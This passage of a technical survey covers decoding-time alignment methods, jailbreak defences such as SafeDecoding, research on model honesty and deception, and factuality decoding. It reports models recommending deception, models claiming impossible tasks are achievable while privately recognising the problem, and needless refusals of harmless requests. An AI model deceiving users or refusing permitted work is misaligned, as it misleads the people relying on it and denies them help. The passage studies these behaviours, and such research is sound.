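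Part of the loss arises because F can't be computed exactly. The method estimates it from a limited number of samples, and the estimate of its logarithm is biased. Training also has to make one set of weights work for every prompt, including unseen ones, while best-of-n compares actual replies to the given prompt. After training, changing n or the reward model requires training again. In return, the model needs only one sample to produce roughly what used to take n.

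### Why training can leave less to choose from

Best-of-n depends on variety among the samples, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems with GRPO, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. The chance that a single program was fully correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 programs was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had concentrated the model's probability on fewer solutions, so some correct ones that the original model occasionally wrote had almost disappeared.

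For example, suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 tries, the model solves the first problem with or without the training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 12%, so the average falls from 96% to 56%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each sample for its own score. Bagirov and colleagues instead maximise *max@k*, the expected score of the best of k samples. Suppose three programs score 0, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. The three pairs have best scores of 0.5, 1 and 1. Each program's credit is the sum of the best scores of the pairs that include it, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67. The mediocre program gets no more credit than the failed one, since neither would be chosen over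 the best. Training therefore does less to favour safe, average attempts over risky ones.

The next table shows the average share of tests passed on held-out problems from CodeContests, the dataset used for training.

| Training | One program | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.317 | 0.710 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.401 | 0.701 |
| Training for max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 |

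Training for max@k loses some of the improvement in single programs but slightly raises the best-of-128 score. On a set of basic Python problems, it raised that score from 0.619 to 0.710.

Best-of-n suits programming unusually well because tests can reliably pick out the one working program among 128 samples. Reward models score helpfulness and harm less reliably, so varied samples are less useful there and riskier. If nearly all of a model's replies to dangerous requests are already refusals, best-of-n can improve little, and it could make the result worse if the reward model overrates a rare harmful answer.

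## Can another model's token probabilities supply alignment?

Decoding with a reward model requires training one first. An aligned language model can take the reward model's place, because its token probabilities already reflect what alignment training rewarded. Developers often release a small aligned model together with the base model it came from. A decoder can compare the two to find what training changed, then apply the same change to a larger base model that has had no alignment training.

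### Borrowing the change from a smaller model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this *emulated fine-tuning*. Three models read the same text, and the decoder combines their probabilities for each possible next token:

p(token) ∝ p_large base(token) × p_small aligned(token) / p_small base(token)

The table works through a dangerous request with two possible openings.

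| Opening | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Ratio of small models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| "Sure" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.45 and 0.1125, which the decoder rescales to add up to 1. Training multiplied the small model's odds of refusing by 36, from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 1. The decoder multiplies the large model's odds by the same factor, from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 1. If the large model had given "I cannot" a probability of 0.01, the same factor would have raised it to only 0.27.

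The ratio of the small aligned model's probabilities to the small base model's serves as a reward. The best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies a base model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), so any aligned model is the best solution for some reward, namely r = β ln(p_aligned/p_base). One pass through each small model gives this ratio for every token in the vocabulary, so the decoder doesn't need a separate scorer for unfinished replies. The result is approximate because the decoder rescales probabilities one token at a time instead of over whole replies. Applying the ratio in reverse can make a large model less safe.

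Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula, which they call *proxy-tuning*, in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They use the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base and chat models to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base, guided | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on open-ended instructions | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School maths problems correct | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
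| Toxic replies | 0% | 67.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Across these tests and a multiple-choice one, guidance closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. It removed all the toxicity measured under greedy decoding and raised truthfulness above the chat model's, but closed only about half of the gap in maths.

The ratio can also make the large model regularly produce tokens that it would almost never choose on its own, which no temperature setting could do. When the small model had learned to put four hash symbols before each final answer, the guided models did so in at least 99.7% of their replies, even though the large base model had no such training.

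Mitchell and colleagues used the method to separate the effects of the two stages of training in three families of models. Combining a large base model with a small model's alignment achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from replacing a small aligned model with a large one. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the model that supplied the alignment. GPT-4 scored the replies, and its judgements of whether a reply contained a factual error matched those of human raters only 61% of the time. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of them.

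They also combined the ratios from two small models, one trained only to be helpful and the other only to be harmless. By changing the weight on each ratio, they could trade helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining. A larger base model improved the trade-off.

### A few words at the right moment

Proxy-tuning runs all three models at every token, although alignment training mostly changes a small share of tokens. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets the large base model write most of the reply and uses a small aligned model only when the base model is uncertain. When the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold (0.4 for Llama-2, 0.3 for the Gemma-2 and OLMo families), the small aligned model supplies the next word. The base model then continues.

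In one of their examples, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many weren't called back, the base model, Llama-2-70B, immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, the small model opens with "Sure, I'd" and later adds "So, let's". The base model then works through the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17.

The rule relies on the base model tending to be uncertain where alignment changes the choice of word. Fei and colleagues looked for positions where the aligned model's choice ranked below third in the base model, which Lin and colleagues call shifted positions. A threshold of 0.5 caught more than 80% of these while flagging only 11% of all positions. Nudging can therefore find many shifted positions from the base model's probabilities, without comparing it with an aligned version, but it still needs another model to supply the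 word.

They tested nudging with greedy decoding on 11 sets of questions covering maths, common sense, general knowledge and simple puzzles. The small model usually supplied about a tenth of the tokens. The table shows average scores.

| Family | Large base | Small aligned | Large base, nudged | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
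| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The most striking result was on a task that involves joining the last letters of words. The large Gemma-2 base model solved 6.7% of the problems and the small aligned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, more than the large aligned model's 82.0%. Presumably the large base model was able to do the task but didn't approach it correctly, while the small model had the right approach but made mistakes.

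On smaller samples of the same tests, nudging beat proxy-tuning by about 5 to 10 points in each family. It added only about 15% to the running time of Llama-2-70B. URIAL, which puts sample exchanges in the prompt, did much worse than nudging on these tests, but slightly better on everyday instructions with Llama-2 and Gemma-2.

GPT-4o also rated the base models' replies as safer with nudging. But the rule can fail as a safeguard when a base model is confident about a harmful reply. In the example above, the large base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9, which is far above the threshold, so the small aligned model cannot supply a refusal. Proxy-tuning would raise the probability of refusal to 0.8 in the same case.

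### Changing the strength after training

If a developer has both the aligned model and the model it started from, a decoder can make the alignment weaker or stronger. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix the two sets of logits:

logits = λ · (aligned model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (starting model's logits)

Setting λ to 0 gives the starting model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. In the earlier example with three openings, training raised the probability of "I cannot" from 0.10 to 0.90. With λ = 0.5 that probability is 0.50, and with λ = 2 it is 0.9985.

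For an ideally trained model, applying λ is equivalent to training with a KL penalty of β/λ instead of β. The ratio of aligned to starting probabilities is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to the power λ makes it proportional to exp(λr/β). Setting λ to 2 therefore matches training with half the penalty, though again only approximately when decoding one token at a time.

To test the match, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained summarisation models with penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. They compared these with a single model, trained at 0.1, whose alignment strength they varied during decoding. The two approaches generally had similar win rates against the same opponents, even at λ = 10. A developer can therefore find a good penalty by varying the strength during decoding, then train one model with that penalty to avoid running two models for every user.

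Setting the guidance strength λ too high damages the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against it at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 its words began to run together. In another test, a model had to rewrite arguments without adding claims of its own. It added less at λ = 2 than at low values, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Liu, Han and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the strength of proxy-tuning. Answers to misleading questions grew more truthful as the strength rose to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance led the model to decline more questions.

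*Alignment-aware decoding* uses the same pair of models to get more out of preference training already done. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) point out that even perfect preference training leaves some of the starting model's habits in place. Suppose the starting model gives a worse token a probability of 0.60 and a better one 0.06, and DPO changes these to 0.50 and 0.25. Greedy decoding still picks the worse token, even though training lowered its probability and more than quadrupled that of the better one.

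Their decoder chooses the token whose probability rose by the largest factor. It considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the top choice under the trained model, which is the min-p rule with a cutoff of 0.1. Without this limit, it could choose a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million. The method amounts to realignment with an unlimited λ, restricted to the tokens that pass the cutoff.

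Forty people comparing pairs of replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding of the same DPO model 58.7% of the time, and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time. For OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, GPT-4 Turbo chose the alignment-aware reply over the greedy one in 71.5% and 75.2% of comparisons. Alignment-aware decoding did less well with a very small Qwen model, losing to greedy decoding on one of two tests, and gave mixed results for models trained with standard reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

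These tests measure general preference, so they provide little evidence about refusals. They do show that greedy decoding can leave unused part of what a model learned in training. Berdoz and colleagues also trained the gain into the weights by using the method's replies as preferred examples for further DPO. A model that had seen a tenth of the preference data then nearly matched one trained on all of it.

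### Acting on the first tokens

Since the opening of a reply does so much to settle whether it is safe, some methods change the probabilities only there. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, fine-tuned a copy of each model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of a reply, the decoder moves the original probability p away from its starting value in the direction of the copy's probability p′, and beyond it:

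new p = p + 3 · (p′ − p)

If fine-tuning raised the probability of "I cannot" from 0.10 to 0.30, the decoder would assign it 0.70. The decoder chooses only among tokens that rank high in both models, and after two tokens the original model generates the rest alone. This adds 3% to 7% to the time per token.

Six kinds of attempts to bypass the weak safeguards of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, succeeded 40% to 100% of the time before the intervention and 0% to 9% after it. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which would count a reply as safe even if the model refused and then agreed to help, as it did in 31 of 250 replies. GPT-4's separate harmfulness scores also fell sharply, so the improvement was real, but two tokens can't guarantee that the rest of the reply will follow them.

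Xu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding slightly reduced quality on ordinary requests. On a ten-point test, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, later found a larger loss. On a five-point scale, Llama-2's average fell from 4.11 to 3.56, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported a fall from 4.45 to 4.32 on the same kind of test. With Gemma-2-9B, SafeDecoding often produced an empty reply.

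Gu and colleagues' own method needs no second model. They collect the first tokens of a model's refusals and start every reply with one of them, usually "I". This rules out opening with "Sure" but still allows "I'd be happy to help", so whether the model refuses or helps still depends on its own weights. For Vicuna, the method cut the average success rate of eight kinds of jailbreak from 78.5% to 8%.

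The next table shows what this cost on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on programming problems.

| Model | Needless refusals, before | Needless refusals, after | Programs correct, before | Programs correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 41.2% | 42.4% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.0% | 36.0% | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0% | 20.8% | 58.5% | 51.8% |

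Gu and colleagues describe both side effects as slight. That is fair for Llama-2's refusals, but Gemma-2 refused 52 of 250 harmless requests, up from 30, and Qwen2.5 lost more than eight points on programming. Maths scores hardly changed. A fixed first token makes refusal easier on every request, because it carries no information about which requests are dangerous.

A decoder can also contrast a model with itself. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run the same model with two system prompts, one that encourages safe replies and one that has the opposite effect. They subtract a multiple α of the second set of logits from the first. If the safe prompt gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.6, the unsafe prompt gives it 0.1, and α is 0.5, subtracting raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.82.

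Over seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmless replies rose from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4%. For a Llama-2 model fine-tuned without safety examples, it rose from 50.4% to 92.2%. The models' weights stayed the same, but the prompts used to get the higher scores were lists of numbers that the researchers had trained on 600 example replies, so training supplied part of the safety here too. Every request in these tests was harmful, so the scores don't measure whether the models also started refusing harmless requests.

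### What a small model cannot pass on

If a developer switches off the small models in proxy-tuning or nudging, the large base model writes as it did before. Its own weights never contained the alignment, and the decoding procedure only combined probabilities that other weights had produced. Surprisingly, a small model can steer one ten times its size towards refusals, step-by-step layouts and a helpful tone, which suggests that alignment training teaches these in a similar way at different sizes. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make larger models invent fewer details when describing images.

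The similarity is weaker in some model families than in others. At the positions where training had changed the large model's choice, Fei and colleagues checked how often the new choice was among the small aligned model's top three. It was 58% to 88% of the time for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but only 38% to 47% of the time for OLMo.

The small model also has to be able to identify harmful requests. Suppose it can't identify the harm in a technical request, so alignment training leaves its probabilities unchanged at 0.2 and 0.8. Both ratios are then 1, and the large model still opens with "Sure" 90% of the time, even if it has the knowledge to identify the harm. A large model with its own alignment training could use that knowledge to refuse.

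Skills transfer less well than conversational behaviour. In proxy-tuning, the small models had more influence on the left-hand side of equations, which sets out the calculation, than on the right, which gives the result. Much of the 70B model's guidance in maths therefore came from a model that solves only 23% of the problems alone. In programming, a guided model could do worse than its guide. On a set of data-science problems, guidance from a specialised 7B model raised the share that the 70B base model solved within ten attempts from 43.9% to 50.6%, but the 7B model alone solved 53.6%, and a specialised 70B model solved 67.6%.

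A newer base model can make up for some of this. When Llama-2-7B-chat nudged Gemma-2-27B, the pair solved 65.3% of school maths problems, compared with 48.5% for Llama-2-70B-chat. Gemma-2-27B's own aligned version solved 85.4%, however, so nudging was only a partial substitute for aligning the model itself.

Long reasoning is a harder case, and Fei and colleagues leave open whether nudging can guide a model to backtrack and correct itself. Li, Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that the two kinds continued to differ throughout a reply, so a guide would have to step in far more often than nudging does. But small and large reasoning models behaved alike, so a small guide might at least be able to insert "wait" at the right points.

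These methods need token probabilities, so outsiders can rarely try them on the strongest commercial models. Liu, Han and colleagues guided GPT-3.5 using the five token probabilities that OpenAI returned at each step, but they could do this only for multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy on those questions rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

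## Does honesty depend on how the answer is sampled?

Proxy-tuning raised a large base model's score for truthful answers, but such a score can measure several different things. A model is accurate if what it says is true, and honest, in the strict sense, if what it says matches what it internally represents as true. If a model's weights encode Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is honest but wrong. If the weights encode Canberra and the model says "Sydney" to agree with the user, the answer is both wrong and dishonest. Some researchers instead measure whether a model advises people to deceive others, which it could do without saying anything it represents as false.

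### Dilemmas in which honesty has a price

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, measured the advice models gave on everyday dilemmas with one honest option and one deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000. Some dilemmas came from their new dataset, DoubleBind, and others from an existing one, DailyDilemmas, to which they added similar penalties for honesty.

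People decided which option counted as honest, and some of their labels are weak evidence of a model's own honesty. In one case, a babysitter has fed a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma 3 27B recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, mainly to protect the child from the parents' anger. The researchers label this recommendation deceptive, though many people would call it kind.

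The main tests covered six open models: three sizes of Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen 3, and Olmo 3 7B. The researchers measured a model's immediate answer by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" straight after the dilemma. To measure its reasoned answer, they had the model write 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or as many as it chose, before they read the same two probabilities.

The models' immediate answers favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and honesty tended to become less likely the more a model would have to give up by being honest. Reasoning made honest answers more likely in all three model families, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, although the amount hardly mattered. In earlier experiments on people, by contrast, time pressure increased honesty.

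To test stability, Yuan and colleagues sampled five reasoned answers to each dilemma at T = 1.0 and checked how often the last four differed from the first. A large proportion of deceptive recommendations became honest, while honest ones seldom changed. The same happened when they reworded the dilemmas, swapped the order of the options, or added random noise to one of the model's middle layers at every token. The noise had 2% of the magnitude of the last token's vector.

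In a sample of answers that Gemma 3 27B gave after reasoning, the model assigned its final choice a probability above 0.9, so resampling only the final "A" or "B" would seldom change the answer. Most of the variation in answers must come from the reasoning, where sampling can change the text at many points before the final choice.

### Can a reader see the decision coming?

Yuan and colleagues took equal numbers of Gemma's reasoning texts that ended in honest and deceptive recommendations, and cut off each text just before it revealed the choice. They then had Gemini 3 Flash predict the choice. It identified about 97% of the honest endings but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, a rate they describe as no better than chance.

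That description understates how much evidence the reasoning provides. A rater that guessed at random would do as badly on the honest endings as on the deceptive ones. Gemini missed many deceptive endings because it usually expected honesty, but when it predicted deception it was almost always right. With 100 texts of each kind, these figures mean that it predicted deception 56 times and was right 53 times.

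In a second version, the researchers kept the first 1,000 words of each text, which sometimes left the decision visible. For three models, the raters then identified 70% to 81% of the deceptive endings and 93% to 99% of the honest ones.

### Why the rarer answer flips more often

Yuan and colleagues call deception *metastable*, meaning it lasts only until something disturbs it. They suggest that honest answers occupy a large region of the model's internal space and deceptive answers small ones. A disturbance is then more likely to push the model out of a deceptive region than out of the honest one, and reasoning is a long series of small disturbances.

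Simple arithmetic predicts the same difference in flip rates without any geometry. Let p be the probability that a sampled answer to a particular dilemma is deceptive. As with refusals, two samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and each order accounts for half of that. Averaged over dilemmas, the flip rates are:

deceptive answers that flip = E[ p(1 − p) ] / E[ p ]

honest answers that flip = E[ p(1 − p) ] / E[ 1 − p ]

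The two rates have the same numerator, so the flip rate for deceptive answers divided by the rate for honest ones equals the ratio of honest answers to deceptive ones. Whatever the model's internal states look like, deceptive answers must flip four times as often as honest ones if 80% of sampled answers are honest, and nine times as often if 90% are. The table shows two invented sets of 100 dilemmas, both with 80% honest answers.

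| Dilemmas | Deceptive answers that flip | Honest answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 have p = 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 70 have p = 0, 10 have p = 1, 20 have p = 0.5 | 25% | 6.25% |

The models could differ in how often their answers flip overall, and geometry might help explain that. But deceptive answers are more likely to flip than honest ones because they are rarer. The same reasoning applies to rewording if the original wording is just one of several equivalent versions. It also applies to noise that leaves the overall share of honest answers unchanged, because equal numbers of answers must then flip each way.

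### What is left for geometry to explain?

Redrawing answers from the same distribution can't raise the average level of honesty, but reasoning did. The geometric account offers an explanation. Suppose each sentence of reasoning turned 2% of honest answers deceptive and 18% of deceptive answers honest. The share of honest answers would then climb from 80% towards 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02), or 90%.

Yuan and colleagues looked for such a drift by asking the model for an immediate answer after each sentence of its reasoning. They used cases in which reasoning changed the answer, with as many changes from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest. Runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones. This is good evidence that honest answers are more persistent once the model starts to reason, but the same pattern would appear if the arguments in the reasoning tended to favour honesty.

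They also tested the geometry more directly by taking pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same recommendation and moving step by step from one text's final internal vector to the other's. The table shows how often the probability of the model's choice stayed above 0.5 at every step.

| Model | Between honest answers | Between deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 84% |
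| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% |

The results for Olmo and the larger Gemma fit the idea of deceptive islands. In the other two models, a small difference appeared only with a lot of added noise. Deceptive answers flipped more often in all the models, so separate islands can't be the general cause.

Other results suggest simpler explanations. A model's answer often became honest as soon as the prompt asked for reasoning, before the model had written any. The change of prompt could explain this, but movement through the model's internal space during reasoning could not, because it hadn't begun. Models also tended to favour whichever option came last, and reasoning reduced this bias, so some deceptive immediate answers may have had more to do with the order of the options than with honesty. Noise had almost no effect on immediate answers, although Yuan and colleagues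 attribute this to having added it only once.

Models also differed in which dilemmas reasoning helped them answer honestly. Among the dilemmas where reasoning switched at least one model in a pair to an honest answer, it switched both in only 17% on average. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that each model has its own internal landscape. It could equally mean that different dilemmas are borderline for different models.

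### Deception scores at different temperatures

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) varies the temperature, which Yuan and colleagues didn't do. It uses logic puzzles with no stated reason to deceive. Each prompt lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. The model must answer "Yes" or "No." Some puzzles have a complete chain, and others are missing one link. After a puzzle with a missing link, the model gets an easier question about a shorter stretch of the chain that includes the same gap.

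The researchers calculate two scores:

intention = ln( P("Yes" | complete chain) / P("No" | broken chain) )

behaviour = P( wrong about the long chain and right about the short one )

If a model gets 90% of the complete chains right but only 45% of the broken ones, its intention score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The final scores also use reversed questions ("cannot contact?"), which cancel out any general preference for the word "Yes". Wu, Du and colleagues treat high values on both scores together as strong evidence of deception.

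But a model can score highly on both without lying. Suppose it can follow a chain of five people but not ten, and answers that people are connected whenever it can't follow the chain. It will do well on complete chains and badly on broken ones, then answer the short question correctly. The scores measure a systematic inconsistency, which could come from dishonesty or from limited ability.

Both scores changed little when the researchers varied the temperature of OpenAI models from 0 to 1 on ten-person puzzles. Differences between models were much larger. The behaviour score on such puzzles was 0.62 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.28 for GPT-4o and zero for o4-mini.

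These stable scores don't contradict the unstable recommendations in the dilemmas. The deception scores are averages over 1,000 puzzles per condition, so, like average refusal rates, they could stay level while many individual answers flipped in both directions. The puzzles also require only a one-word answer, which gives sampling fewer chances to change the result than several paragraphs of written reasoning would.

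*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing strict honesty. Users ask for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects, and the model writes its thoughts and its reply separately. The researchers count a reply as deceptive if the model recognises the problem in its thoughts but presents the request as achievable in its reply. If the model misses the problem altogether, they record a failure of ability, which happened in only 2% of cases. Written thoughts are an imperfect guide to what a model represents internally, but they help to separate lies from mistakes.

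Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the rate of deceptive replies depended strongly on the model and the prompt. They collected one reply per prompt, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, so they didn't test the effect of sampling. Without added pressure, the rate was 2.5% for GPT-5.5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 90.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the user warned of bad consequences for failure, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 55.0%. A reminder to be honest, with permission to refuse, cut the average for four other models from 63.1% to 17.7%.

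### Does temperature make answers less accurate?

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy at three temperatures. They asked 1,200 questions about the introductions to Wikipedia articles, which they included in the prompt. They also made versions of the articles with invented names, dates and numbers. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over three seeds at the two higher temperatures.

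| Model and articles | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, real | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B, invented | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, real | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, invented | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.1% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points between T = 0 and T = 1.0. The advantage of familiar facts stayed at about three points throughout. However, the answers were short and the information was in the prompt, so the test measures reading and reasoning more than recall. A model that has to recall an obscure fact may spread its probability over several candidates, so temperature could affect its answer more.

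### Looking for facts between the layers

Temperature can't move a true answer above a false one that the model ranks first. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues introduced DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), which tries to do this without a second model. It builds on the idea that later layers add factual information that earlier ones lack. If so, a token whose probability rises sharply between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be true.

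Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, give the rule:

score(token) = ln( q_final(token) / q_early(token) ), if q_final(token) ≥ α · max q_final

Here q_final holds the usual next-token probabilities, and q_early holds the probabilities the model would give if it skipped the layers after an early one, as in the logit lens. DoLa discards any token whose probability is below the cut-off, as min-p does, and applies the softmax to the remaining scores. For each new token, it picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, measured by a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Developers choose the range of layers to search beforehand by testing on sample questions.

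Suppose the final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.50, "Canberra" 0.46 and "Melbourne" 0.04, and α is 0.1. The cut-off is 0.05, so "Melbourne" is excluded. If the early layer gives "Sydney" 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.10, the ratios of final to early probability are 1.25 and 4.6. After rescaling, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.79 and becomes the top choice.

The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice form measures the probability a model assigns to each of several ready-made answers. In the table, "first" is the share of questions for which the designated true answer scores highest, and "total" is the average share of probability on all the true answers. The figures for the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models come from *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), and those for Llama-3.1 and 3.2 come from *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues,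 2025). Each cell gives the result without DoLa and then with it.

| Source | Model | First | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 25.3% → 34.6% | 40.4% → 56.5% |
| | LLaMA-65B | 30.8% → 33.3% | 46.5% → 58.7% |
| | Mistral-7B | 30.8% → 35.1% | 48.0% → 56.3% |
| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 34.2% → 33.4% | 60.4% → 64.2% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 34.7% → 29.9% | 64.0% → 63.3% |
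| | Llama-3-8B | 34.7% → 34.2% | 64.1% → 64.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6% → 38.7% | 58.6% → 56.7% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% → 33.2% | 52.1% → 51.7% |

DoLa helped all six models that Sakai and colleagues tested. It helped LLaMA-7B the most, which was the weakest model without it. The Llama models in the other two comparisons gained little or nothing.

Another test, FACTOR, offers four continuations of a passage, only one of them factually correct. On its expert questions, DoLa lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 47.0% for Llama-2-7B and from 67.0% to 55.5% for Llama-3-8B. Sakai and colleagues used the encyclopedia and news questions, and chose the range of layers separately for each set. Their own variants, which use the model's attention to choose the early layer, beat ordinary decoding in many of those tests but differed little from DoLa. With LLaMA-7B on the encyclopedia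 questions, the best variant scored 62.6% and DoLa 62.1%. DoLa seems to depend heavily on choosing the right layers for each task.

Yu and colleagues found one reason the contrast can be weak. For 1,000 trivia questions, the early-layer probabilities that DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B had an average entropy of 11.75. An even spread over the model's 128,256 tokens would give 11.76. Dividing the final-layer probabilities by nearly equal numbers hardly changes their ranking, so DoLa then behaves much like ordinary decoding with a cut-off.

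### From multiple choice to free answers

A multiple-choice score shows which of the supplied answers a model gives the highest probability, but the model might write none of them. If it gives a true answer a probability of one in a trillion and a false answer a tenth of that, it is marked correct, even though it would almost certainly write something else.

When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, raters judge truth and informativeness separately, so a reply that avoids the question can count as true. Switching from greedy decoding to DoLa lowered the share of truthful replies from Llama-3.1-8B from 88.9% to 79.1% and raised the share of informative replies from 42.0% to 66.5%. At least 45.6% of the DoLa replies were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 42.0% of the greedy replies. But the share of false replies also rose, from 11.1% to 20.9%. If every false reply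 was informative, the share of informative replies that were false rose from 27% to 31%. DoLa therefore made the model answer more questions, apparently without making its answers more reliable.

DoLa made almost no difference on ordinary factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 67.0% of one set of trivia questions correctly with greedy decoding and 67.3% with DoLa. For Llama-2-7B, Wu, Zhu and colleagues found 41.07% with greedy decoding and 41.10% with DoLa. So a gain on multiple-choice questions about misconceptions is poor evidence that a model will state more facts correctly in its own words.

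Newer methods contrast the model with a damaged version of itself. PruneCD makes the damaged version by skipping the layers whose removal lowers TruthfulQA scores most. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised truthfulness to 92.8% and informativeness to 85.2%, but trivia accuracy only to 67.5%. LayerCake instead stops some layers from using punctuation or the main content words, and it raised Llama-2-7B's trivia accuracy from 41.1% to 51.1%. If other groups reproduce that gain, the weights contain many facts that greedy decoding doesn't produce. However, contrasting can't supply a fact that the weights lack, and some confident errors remain after both DoLa and repeated sampling.

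## Is poor calibration a fault of the weights or of the sampling?

A wrong answer does less damage if the model signals that it may be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Some ways of measuring confidence depend on the decoder more than others.

### Measuring confidence

A model has *next-token calibration* if, of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% turn out to be the next token in real text. When a multiple-choice question has a one-letter answer, the probability of that letter then shows how sure the model is of the answer. But in a free answer, a model can spread its probability over "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so no single token's probability shows how sure it is of the city.

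*Semantic confidence* is the share of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven replies name Canberra in various wordings, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, so the semantic confidence is 70%. To find out whether 70% is the right level, researchers take many questions with similar confidence and check how often the most common answer is correct.

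*Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

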